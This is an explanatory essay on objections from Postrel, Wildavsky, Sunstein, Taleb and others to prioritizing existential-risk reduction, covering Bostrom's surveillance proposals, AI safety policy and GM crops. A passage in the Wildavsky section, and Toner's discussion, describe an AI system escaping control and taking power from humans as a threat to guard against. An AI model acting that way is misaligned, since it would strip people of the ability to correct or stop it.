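# Dynamist and Accelerationist Objections to Minimizing Civilizational Risk

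## What risk-minimization asks for, and who rejects it

Risk-minimization is the view that reducing existential risk should take priority over civilization's other goals, including economic growth and scientific discovery. The philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, both at Oxford when they wrote, made its best-known arguments. Ord set out an order of priorities for humanity, and Bostrom asked what kind of government could survive the invention of a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Their opponents are essayists, physicists, investors and economists. They deny that a civilization can make safety its overriding aim without becoming poor, ignorant or unfree, though most of them agree that human extinction would be a disaster.

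### Security before everything else

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, also titled *The Precipice* (2020), he explained potential as the set of futures that humanity could still bring about. Extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, or an inescapable dystopia would close off nearly all of them. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, but it was not an existential catastrophe by this definition because the survivors kept their civilization going.

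The definition of existential catastrophe includes dystopia, so a permanent world tyranny set up to prevent extinction would itself qualify. Bostrom also counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Two of the outcomes that critics expect from risk-minimization are therefore among those it is meant to prevent, and much of the disagreement is about how likely they are.

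The argument for putting existential risks first is that humanity would get no second try. Societies ordinarily learn from accidents. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the fault, and later aircraft fly more safely. But after an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. Ord concludes that existential risks call for "foresight rather than trial and error", and he doubts that humanity has much foresight, since its power over nature has grown far faster than its wisdom in using it.

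Ord's ultimate goal is existential security, a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low", and keeping it low is the hard part. *What is existential security*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that reprints long passages of Ord's book, includes his worked example. If the risk stays at 1 percent per century, humanity lasts another 100 centuries on average, only about 5 percent of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead falls by a tenth each century, from 1 percent to 0.9 to 0.81 and so on, humanity has a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord therefore speaks of a risk budget for the whole of the future, which each generation has to use sparingly. He does not ask for zero risk, which he thinks is impossible to achieve and possibly harmful to pursue.

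Security is the opening stage of a longer plan. Humanity gets itself out of immediate danger and builds institutions that catch new dangers early. It then enters the long reflection, a long period in which a secure humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems. Only afterwards does it set about fulfilling its potential. Proposals for the length of the reflection differ by orders of magnitude. According to *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Ord suggested "centuries (or more)" and the philosopher William MacAskill perhaps a million years. (The economist Robin Hanson thinks the whole idea a bad one.)

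Such patience seems less extreme given Ord's estimate of what would be lost by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies beyond human reach every year, but in *The Precipice* he puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion annually. A century of delay would therefore lose about one part in fifty million, and any measure that reduced existential risk by more than that would outweigh the loss. This calculation leaves out the people who would die in the meantime of diseases that a faster civilization would have cured, and the objection to delay starts with them.

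Ord did not propose halting technology. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that slowing it would be extremely difficult in practice because a country that held back would see others run ahead, and added, "I don't recommend that we try." He preferred to work on wisdom, which for him included international institutions that let states act in their common interest.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

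*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the starkest answer in the literature to how strong such institutions would have to be. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

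His main example is an alternative history of nuclear fission. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He supposes instead that passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, since others would have rediscovered it, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Among billions of people, hundreds would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

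The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is now in that condition, which has three parts. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns. Second, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

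Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He deliberately sets this threshold well below existential catastrophe because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in government. He supposes that even people who distrust surveillance would accept a great deal of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

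Black balls can take forms other than cheap weapons. One technology might make a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker, so that mutual fear drove both sides to strike. Another might give very many people an incentive to do slightly harmful things that add up to a disaster, as burning fossil fuels would have done if the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. An experiment might also carry a hidden hazard that well-intentioned and well-coordinated people missed.

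Bostrom then looks for ways to stabilize such a world. He rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic, since it would require nearly all inventive activity to stop everywhere, and as an existential catastrophe in its own right. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. He thinks improving people's motives would achieve little against cheap weapons. He guesses that eliminating half of the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because very few people would have to use a sufficiently powerful weapon to cause a catastrophe.

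That leaves policing and global governance. For policing, he sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers watch the suspicious cases and send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance would forbid states to use a black-ball technology and compel reluctant states to police their own citizens. He compares a state that refused on privacy grounds to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists. He also argues that waiting for clear evidence of a threat could be fatal, because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a blogger might turn a laboratory's published result into a recipe for mass killing within days.

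Critics often mention the neck tags but leave out Bostrom's many qualifications. He regards the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and world governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he gives no overall verdict. He discusses the dangers of both only briefly, and warns readers not to infer that he thinks them slight. For example, despots could protect themselves from rebellion, and a world government captured by a pernicious ideology could end political progress for good. He concedes in an endnote that someone who cares a lot about people now dying of old age, or about suffering that better technology would relieve, may find that natural losses outweigh the technological dangers. His practical advice is to begin with partial measures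 in the fields where black balls seem most likely, above all biotechnology.

Despite these hedges, Bostrom still holds that only much stronger policing and governance could give *general* protection, and that the world may need them before anyone identifies a particular danger. He even allows that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough. Critics who fear a permanent remedy built in advance are therefore objecting to something he does defend, though only as one consideration among several.

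### Is this an unusually dangerous time?

The case for giving security priority now depends partly on a claim about the present, which Jebari and Adler (2025) divide into two parts in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. The first is that extinction risk is higher today than at any earlier point in human history. The second is that if humanity gets through the next few centuries, the risk will fall permanently to a very low level.

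Few people dispute that the risk is elevated. Humanity has survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries, from which Ord infers that they pose an extinction risk below about 1 in 1,000 per century. At a constant risk of 1 in 100, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion; at 1 in 1,000, it would have been about 14 percent. For the coming century, Ord puts the total existential risk at one in six, nearly all of it from human activity. That figure is his own judgment, not a measured frequency, and the historical evidence for it is hard to interpret. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, was also aboard and refused. On any of the other three submarines, the consent of the captain and political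 officer would have been enough. Arkhipov's refusal may have prevented a nuclear war, but Ord's own guess is that humanity would survive such a war, so near misses like this are better evidence for the risk of catastrophe than for the risk of extinction.

Future reduction, the claim that the risk will fall, is much more contentious, and the case for astronomical stakes depends on it as well as on the present danger. If the risk stays at one in six per century, the chance of extinction within 1,000 years is 84 percent, as Jebari and Adler calculate, and humanity can expect to survive about five more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would add one century to that expectation. If the risk instead falls almost to zero after this century, eliminating this century's risk would add, in expectation, a sixth of all the time ahead, and Ord thinks that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds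 of millions of years. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2023 that hardly anyone had argued that the risk would fall, beyond brief appeals to growing wisdom.

Jebari and Adler try to fill the gap with theories of international relations which predict that states will eventually unite under a world system of governance, anything from a union of sovereign states to a single world state. Such a system would make war between great powers less likely, calm arms races and ease cooperation against pandemics. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, whom they cite, guesses that a world state will arrive within about 200 years. This argument relies on a long chain of predictions. It is also awkward for risk-minimizers, because the best-developed reason to expect lasting safety is the growth of an institution that several of their critics regard as a catastrophe in itself. Ord has other reasons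 for hope. Humanity may reach a technological ceiling and stop inventing new dangers, and a good institution founded today can reduce risk for many centuries without further effort.

Someone who rejects the time-of-perils claim still has reasons to care about preventing catastrophe. Ord also appeals to the people a catastrophe would kill, a duty to hand on what past generations built, and the possibility that intelligent life exists nowhere else. These reasons support serious spending on prevention, but they give much weaker support to the claim that prevention should outrank every other goal.

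### The objectors

Seven objections recur in the literature:

- Trial and error: the essayist Virginia Postrel holds that societies learn through decentralized experiment, which central control stifles.
- Incoherent precaution: critics of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action before science has established a harm, reply that forbidding a technology is dangerous too.
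- The cost of delay: the investor Marc Andreessen and several economists count the lives and income lost while a useful technology waits.
- Thermodynamics: effective accelerationists, whose movement began in 2022, claim that physics itself favours growth.
- Unpredictable knowledge: the physicist David Deutsch argues that nobody can foresee future discoveries, and so nobody can know which ones to forbid.
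- Dispersed knowledge: followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek say that no planner can gather the scattered, often unspoken knowledge that steering technology would take.
- World government: Hanson and the investor Peter Thiel fear that a state able to prevent every catastrophe would bring stagnation or tyranny.

These objections have different targets. If physics favoured unlimited growth, that would count against a safety rule for a single laboratory. The fear of world government does not apply to such a rule if a national agency can enforce it.

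### Four questions for any restriction

Which objections apply to a restriction depends on what activity it covers, what triggers it, when it ends, and what enforcement it needs. A targeted restriction defines these terms narrowly, limiting a named activity on a stated trigger and leaving other technology free. One with open-ended terms tends towards what Postrel calls stasis, a society held stable or steered by central control.

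Bostrom's own proposals fall at both ends of this range. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers no longer buy their own machines. This restricts one specific activity, and enforcing it means inspecting a few firms and checking their clients. His surveillance system would cover everything that everyone does, so enforcement would reach into every home. It would be built without a trigger, so that it is ready before a threat appears, and it has no end date. Bostrom himself quotes a warning that such an architecture would be difficult to dismantle once established. The DNA proposal also has no end date, and Bostrom names no finding that would bring it into force. A legislature that adopted it would have to supply both, or a rule meant for one dangerous machine could outlast the danger.

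## Postrel's dynamism and stasis, and their use in the AI debate

In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel, then the editor of the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that the main political division of her time was between two attitudes to the future. Dynamists welcome a society that changes through decentralized trial and error, with nobody directing the outcome. Stasists want the future to be stable, or at least controlled. She drew her examples from trade, immigration, biotechnology and the early Internet. In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used the same division to explain why proposals for AI safety made so many people angry.

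### Stability, control and the open future

Postrel begins with the first 1995 episode of *Crossfire*, a CNN debate show that set the left against the right. The producers put Jeremy Rifkin, an anti-technology activist, on the opposite side from the conservative columnist Pat Buchanan, but the two men agreed about nearly everything. Both said that new technology was destroying jobs, that ordinary people could not cope, and that government ought to bring back the old economy. The year before, both had signed a letter against a world trade agreement, along with the feminist Gloria Steinem and the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly. Postrel argues that the Cold War had kept such people apart, and that once it ended, they found that they shared a dread of an unpredictable future.

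Postrel divides stasists into reactionaries and technocrats. Reactionaries value stability and want to restore a real or imagined past and keep it unchanged. Kirkpatrick Sale, for example, who ended his speeches by smashing computers with a sledgehammer, wanted self-sufficient towns of five to ten thousand people. Technocrats value control and favour progress as long as experts plan it. They look for the "one best way", an idea that spread from Frederick Taylor's studies of factory efficiency. In 1974, for instance, federal officials drew up a plan to ration gasoline at 41, 37 or 33 gallons a month per driver, depending on local public transport.

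A technocrat can want a great deal of growth. *Progress and Its Enemies*, an essay on Postrel's book 26 years after its publication, points out that stasis in her sense means growth along a known and predictable path, not zero growth. Ord and Bostrom both reject a general halt to technology, but critics can still accuse them of stasis, because a plan to steer technology could be technocratic.

Postrel also argues that technocrats build agencies to manage change and reactionaries then use them to stop it. Her main example is the silicone-gel breast implant. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended most sales. Its commissioner, David Kessler, explained that the law required manufacturers to show that the implants were safe, so the agency did not have to prove harm. Postrel maintains that no scientific evidence linked the implants to serious disease, and that activists who disapproved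 of them anyway had campaigned for the moratorium. Anyone who proposes a regulator for a dangerous technology has to consider that later officials may use its powers for purposes its founders never intended, which is easier if the burden of proof lies with the inventor.

Postrel's objection applies most directly to risk-minimization in her discussion of Al Gore, who wrote in 1992 that rescuing the environment should become "the central organizing principle for civilization". She finds a principle of this kind in every stasist programme, and risk-minimization looks like another. However, Ord puts existential risk first in order to keep as many futures open as possible. Dynamists also want an open future, and extinction would end all experimentation. The disagreement is over whether a society can protect its openness by making one goal supreme.

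### Rules a dynamist can accept

Postrel does not want a society without rules. In Reason's *The Bonds of Life*, an article she adapted from the book, she calls it nonsensical to accuse the opponents of detailed regulation of wanting chaos. What matters to her is the sort of rules a society has, and she lists five characteristics of dynamist ones:

- They allow people to act on their own knowledge. When the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York in 1966, the state required him to take a test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, styles he had spent his career replacing. Postrel connects such cases with Hayek's objection to planners, known as the knowledge problem.
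- They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. A shipping container can hold chainsaws or Barbie dolls. The Internet's basic protocols treat packets of data in the same way, whatever is in them, so the network could later carry things its designers had never imagined.
- They permit credible, understandable, enduring and enforceable commitments. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto imagined starting a button factory with a friend. De Soto has the machine and the skill, the friend has the contacts, and they agree to split the proceeds 60–40. No court will enforce the deal, so the friend goes into business with a relative who makes worse buttons.
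- They protect criticism, competition and feedback. In 1970 Toyota learned that Volkswagen could change the dies on a 1,000-ton press in two hours, half the time Toyota needed. Toyota beat this after six months and eventually reached three minutes, and American carmakers had to reinvent their own production to keep up.
- They establish a framework within which people can create nested, competing sets of more specific rules. In the 1970s, overfishing at Alanya in Turkey was threatening the stocks and causing fights. National law let the local cooperative make its own arrangements, and after more than a decade of experiments it settled on a rota that gives each boat two turns a year at each site. A boat that takes a good spot out of turn meets the boat entitled to it.

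The last characteristic allows very rigid rules at lower levels. Postrel writes that McDonald's may insist on the same menu everywhere as long as there is competition. A strict rule does limited harm when people who dislike it can leave, but people cannot opt out of rules against global catastrophes.

### Wildavsky's case against trial without error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the fullest argument that trial and error makes people *safer*, as well as richer and freer. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he distinguished two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harm, usually through a central authority, as when a government forbids the sale of a drug. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. A drug industry that can develop treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience.

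Postrel used the distinction in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (Forbes ASAP, 1997) to explain why Silicon Valley had overtaken Boston. Interleaf, a Massachusetts software firm, had an outstanding electronic publishing program in the mid-1980s and spent a year removing its bugs. Meanwhile Frame, a Californian rival, took much of its market. Postrel grants that anticipation eliminates known risks well and makes systems reliable, but argues that it fails when the world changes quickly and unexpectedly.

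On 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky wrote a letter to the journal *American Scientist*. The letter, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that nobody can know how a new thing will turn out, so such a rule would forbid everything new and would have ruled out the steam engine. Fewer trials would also leave more existing dangers in place, since the first models of a technology are rarely reliable and become safer only as people use them, find the faults and correct them.

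He added that prevention uses up the resources needed for recovery. Proving that no harm will occur is very expensive, because investigators must rule out one hypothetical danger after another, and that money is no longer available when an unforeseen danger arrives. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, lists wealth, knowledge, energy, communication and the capacity to organize as resources that help against unforeseen trouble. It cites an estimate that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as eliminating every workplace hazard. Anticipation requires much more specific information than recovery does, because someone must know what harm is coming, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making matters worse. Safety measures can also interfere with one another, as Wildavsky and Nichols's *Nuclear Power Regulation*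 warned about the many systems regulators had added to reactors.

His own remedy was variety, because a country that draws its energy from several sources can respond when one fails. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the industry. He also feared that centralized prevention would make surprises worse, because a few large organizations would give the same response everywhere, probably too late and probably wrong.

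Wildavsky accepted some anticipation. In the 1979 letter he calls the choice a matter of balance and says that society should guard against "the most likely or most dangerous" evils. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) described a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread through it and cause a catastrophe. Such a society, they wrote, "would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Ord thinks a few technologies put humanity in roughly this position. If he is right, Wildavsky's principles support a good deal of anticipation, at least for those technologies.

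### Errors that people can learn from

Trial and error improves safety only if people survive the error, notice it and can tell what caused it. One of Postrel's examples meets all three conditions. Walt Disney thought that Autopia, a ride with miniature cars, would teach children at Disneyland the rules of the road. Instead, the children crashed into one another and wrecked 30 of the 36 cars. The park's managers could see the damage and its cause, so they remodelled the ride to keep the cars in their lanes. The loss was small, and a board of experts might have spent months trying to foresee the problem.

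Now suppose that a company trains an AI system that escapes its control and takes power from human beings. People might survive. They might even know exactly which decision had been the mistake. But they could do nothing with the knowledge, because they would no longer be able to stop the system or change it. In his letter, Wildavsky compares refusing risk to a parody of an old gangster film, in which the boss warns Louie that his first mistake will be his last. As a policy for hairdressing or software this is absurd, but for these particular hazards the boss has it right. (Ruin, a loss from which the exposed system cannot recover, also has its own arithmetic, which matters most when people run the risk repeatedly.)

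Even here, a laboratory can learn something from small failures in weaker systems, if those failures resemble the large one it fears. It cannot be sure that they do, because the first system capable of taking power may also be the first to show how such a system behaves.

Harms can also be too thinly spread to notice. Wildavsky and Wildavsky report that the Environmental Protection Agency's safety threshold for factory discharges is one extra death per million people over a lifetime of exposure. In 2003 cancer killed about 1,900 of every million Americans in a single year. No one could detect a pollutant at the threshold in such figures, or even one a hundred times worse. Wildavsky and Wildavsky think such limits are far too strict, and they may well be right about particular chemicals. But if they were wrong, people would not learn it from ordinary experience. The evidence would have to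 come from theory or laboratory tests, which are tools of anticipation.

Feedback can also be misdirected. By Postrel's own account, the lawsuits that followed the FDA's moratorium made breast implants too risky to sell in the United States, although nobody had shown that they caused serious disease. She blames the regulators for this, but the lawsuits were also a decentralized response to supposed errors, and on her reading of the science they were directed at the wrong cause.

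### Toner's sorting of AI safety proposals

Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, is sympathetic to both sides. Toner (2025) begins *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* by saying that critics describe AI safety advocates as enemies of technology or as people who want to eliminate all risk, but the advocates she knows are early adopters of gadgets who admire the industrial revolution and like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. She thinks the critics' real objection is to the advocates' liking for centralized control.

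*Enemies of the Stasis*, a review of Postrel's book from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests that few people love or hate change for its own sake. They favour it when they expect it to serve their core values and resist it when they feel threatened. The review's example is the American left, which was optimistic about the future when it expected to win and became pessimistic when it lost that confidence. Someone can therefore be a dynamist about housing and medicine and a stasist about superhuman AI without contradiction.

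For Toner, the most stasist proposal of all is the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discusses in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which she calls her least favourite paper on existential risk. She puts several AI proposals in the same category:

- Fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. Supporters say that a few projects could coordinate more easily as they approached artificial general intelligence, and that governments could oversee them more easily.
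- Nonproliferation, or limiting the number of people who have access to dangerous AI capabilities.
- Licences for training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Specialists in existential risk treated licensing as their standard recommendation for several months in 2023. Toner helped to organize two workshops that August on how it might work, and concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time.

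She is also wary of the habit of asking people for their "theory of victory", because it focuses attention on a single end state, usually one where one project builds the decisive system.

The argument for fewer projects is stronger than this list suggests, and Wildavsky's preference for variety does not answer it. Having several sources of energy protects a country because the others keep running when one fails, but having several laboratories does not protect the world in this way if any one of them could cause a global catastrophe. If ten laboratories each have an independent 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake, the chance that at least one will do so is nearly 10 percent. But this calculation assumes that each laboratory's risk does not depend on how many rivals it has. A monopolist would be under less pressure to hurry, but it would also face less outside criticism, and whoever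 controlled it would hold enormous power. Toner notes that AI safety advocates have begun to worry more about this concentration of power.

Transparency fits Postrel's criteria well. It gives people information they can act on, makes companies' commitments easier to check, and exposes them to criticism. Toner thinks protecting whistleblowers helps in the same ways. Independent audits support credible commitments and could develop into a nested system of rules. Open models, which outsiders can run and examine, encourage decentralized use and testing, though she would want some precautionary friction before anyone released a frontier model openly. She also favours defensive acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies, but she cannot easily match it to any of Postrel's five characteristics, because they are a test for rules rather than for decisions about which research to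 fund.

Toner says that she does not really have solutions, and she does not think that criticizing bad ones makes the dangers go away. She expects safety advocates to reply that "dynamism doesn't help you if all the humans are dead or totally disempowered", and she agrees. She therefore adds human agency to Postrel's idea, so that an economy in which AI systems invented and competed while people had no say would not count as dynamic. An AI takeover would end dynamism, as would a small group using AI to seize power permanently. A gradual surrender of decisions to machines might end it too. But a government that prevented these outcomes by concentrating power in its own hands would also have failed.

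Postrel's answer to Bostrom's black balls is less satisfying. She writes that if they exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway, but Bostrom's point is that preparation could change that outcome. She is more persuasive when she says that many technologies are likely to be dark gray. Their danger depends on the society that uses them, and treating them all as black in advance would be a mistake.

### Speed, direction and the problem of narrow rules

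One reply to Toner's essay was that speed and direction are different. More housing, better ports and cheaper energy change society in ways people largely understand, but advanced AI and engineered organisms could change many relationships at once in ways nobody can predict. Someone who wants to build much faster while sharply slowing a few technologies holds a different position from someone who wants moderate progress in everything, yet both would fall near the middle of a scale from stasis to dynamism.

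Rapid change can also undermine the rules that Postrel recommends. People keep commitments and build cooperative institutions when they expect conditions to last long enough for cooperation to benefit them. The fishers of Alanya needed more than ten years to work out their rota, and their fishing grounds stayed in the same place during that time. Postrel has a partial answer. Her own summary of *The Future & Its Enemies* (1998) describes creativity and enterprise "operating under predictable rules", so contract law can stay the same while products change. This works as long as people can tell what they have promised and who is liable for damage. If a technology raised new questions about promises and liability faster than courts or cooperatives could answer them, it would weaken both enduring commitments and nested rules, even if no technocrat intervened.

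A single narrow rule is hard to place on Postrel's scale from stasis to dynamism. Bostrom's plan to confine DNA synthesis to a few monitored firms does badly by her criteria because it singles out one kind of machine, overrides what individual scientists know about their own needs, and shelters a handful of firms from competition. Yet it would leave nearly all the rest of science alone. A rule that let any firm sell synthetic DNA if it checked its orders for the genes of dangerous pathogens and submitted to inspection would address the same danger and do better by her criteria. The criteria are useful for choosing between two such rules, but not for judging whether the danger is great enough to justify either. That depends on how likely the harm is and whether anyone could recover from it.

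Postrel's writing on rules supports both sides of the AI debate. She complains that technocracy makes people with new ideas justify them to boards and commissions, and requiring a licence to train a model would do the same. She tolerates strict rules where people can leave, but an AI laboratory that moved abroad to escape a safety rule could still endanger everyone who stayed behind. A rule against global catastrophe would therefore have to belong to the common framework, which she wants to be extremely general and slow to change.

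But Postrel also insists in her Reason article that nobody should have the privilege of running experiments "insulated from the effects of failure". She quotes the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who describes capitalism as a system in which investors stand to lose heavily if they are wrong. A company whose product could kill millions of people can lose no more than it owns, and the rest of the loss would fall on people who never agreed to the experiment. A general rule that whoever imposes a risk must pay for the damage, with compulsory insurance for large risks, would suit a dynamist and would cover chemical plants as well as AI laboratories. But it would not be enough for an error that left no court to award damages and no insurer to pay them. Preventing such an error requires a rule that takes effect before the experiment begins.

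## Genetically modified crops and the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule that applies before an experiment begins. It comes in many versions. Critics say it stifles innovation, and some call it incoherent because it forbids the same measures it demands. One of the longest disputes over it concerns genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. The probability theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors think these crops could do irreversible damage to the whole planet. Supporters of Golden Rice, a GM rice that contains a source of vitamin A, reply that children are going blind because of precaution.

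### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle probably began with the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, in West German environmental law in the 1970s. Its most cited wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, governments that face "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not put off cost-effective protection of the environment merely because the science is still uncertain. This is a weak version of the principle because a government can still decide that a particular measure costs too much.

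A stronger version came from a conference of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at the Wingspread Center in Racine, Wisconsin, in January 1998, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The harm need not be serious, and the precautions need not be cost-effective. Whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". American regulators had placed the burden of proof in the same way when they suspended sales of breast implants in 1992.

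The precautionary principle has many other formulations, and none is universally accepted, as Boyer-Kassem notes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*. An objection that defeats one version may therefore not apply to another.

### Sunstein's objection and More's alternative

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version because it "leads in no direction at all". In the cases that matter, he argues, every option creates some risk to health or the environment, including leaving things as they are. Suppose a government is thinking of banning an insect-resistant crop. The crop might harm butterflies, but without it farmers will spray more insecticide, which might harm farmworkers. Nobody can rule out either harm, so the strong version forbids both the crop and the ban. Sunstein thinks people overlook this partly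 because they falsely believe nature is benign, and so notice only the risks a new technology adds.

The Wingspread participants partly anticipated the problem, since they asked for an examination of all the alternatives, including no action, but they gave no way of ranking them. If a project has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of environmental damage, the expected damage is $10,000. Even if its expected net benefit is $10 million, the strong version of the principle, read literally, requires the developer to prove that the damage will not occur, and it would do so however large the benefit.

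Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, had by 2006 accepted it for the hazards that concern risk-minimizers most. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) accepts a version limited to catastrophes, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions when the costs come immediately and the benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the worst case. A regulator might then use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005) describes as particularly important for extremely bad outcomes. For harms that are irreversible but poorly understood, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators buy an "option" by paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. The option's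 value depends on how much they will learn by waiting.

The philosopher Max More wanted to replace the precautionary principle. His proactionary principle, which dates from 2004, starts from people's freedom to innovate and requires those who would restrict it to justify the restriction. They must rely on the available science instead of popular fears, count the benefits that the restriction would forgo, and keep it in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. More also complains that precaution prevents people from learning by experiment. His principle works for the insect-resistant crop because it requires the government to weigh the harm to butterflies against the benefit to farmworkers. It works less well for technologies that might destroy civilization, because those who would restrict them might not have the evidence until too late. More's demand for proportion does let a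 very large harm count at a low probability, so how well his principle handles such technologies depends largely on how much proof he would require.

### Ruin and repeated exposure

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) redefine the principle in terms of ruin, meaning irrecoverable loss, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and cannot keep playing, or a species goes extinct. They would apply the principle only when harm could spread through an entire system and end in ruin. Whoever proposes the action would then have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. For harm that stays local, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

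The distinction depends on how harm is distributed and how far it can spread. Human weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs more than ten average adults. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people. When harm has fat tails, a single event can outweigh all the others combined, so a long calm period may be misleading. Taleb and colleagues point to the 2008 financial crisis, which followed two decades of stability that economists had called the great moderation. They apply the precautionary principle only where the tails are fat and the exposure is systemic.

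This also answers the common joke that a cautious person could never cross the road. One pedestrian's death does not cause others to die, and if anything it makes them more careful. Similarly, Taleb and colleagues do not apply the precautionary principle to small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident would be local.

Their most important argument is that even a small risk of ruin becomes a near certainty if it is taken often enough. If each exposure carries an independent probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an annual risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving a century is about 90 percent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is only 37 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero. A person who accepts the risk once because it is small has the same reason to accept it the next time, so Taleb and colleagues conclude that society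 should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

The conclusion follows only if the exposures never stop and p does not shrink too fast. The table shows four cases with the same 0.1 percent risk in the first year.

| What happens to the risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 0.1 percent a year | 90% | 37% |
| It falls by a hundredth of its value each year | 94% | 90% |
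| It stays at 0.1 percent, but exposure ends after 50 years | 95% | 95% |
| There is a one-in-ten chance that the true risk is 1 percent a year, and otherwise it is zero | 94% | 90% |

A single GM crop is probably closest to the last case. A variety of maize either has a ruinous flaw or does not, and sowing a harmless variety for the thousandth time is no more dangerous than sowing it for the first. A steady stream of new varieties, each with a small chance of a ruinous flaw, would be more like the first case.

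The same example supports Taleb and colleagues in another respect, because it shows that a good safety record is weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. Farmers have grown GM crops commercially for about 30 years. In the last case, 30 years without a disaster would lower the estimated probability that the crop is dangerous only from 10 percent to about 7.6 percent.

### Whether modified crops could cause ruin

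Taleb and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle applies to GM crops. Modified plants can cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate them. Nearly everyone is also exposed through food, since about 90 percent of American corn was GM by 2014 and many processed foods contain corn syrup, oil or starch. Taleb and colleagues distinguish genetic engineering from traditional breeding. When a breeder's new variety had a hidden fault, it usually died out locally, whereas an engineered variety can cover large parts of the world within a few years. They add that planting one crop over huge areas is already risky, as the Irish potato famine showed, and that genetic engineering increases the risk.

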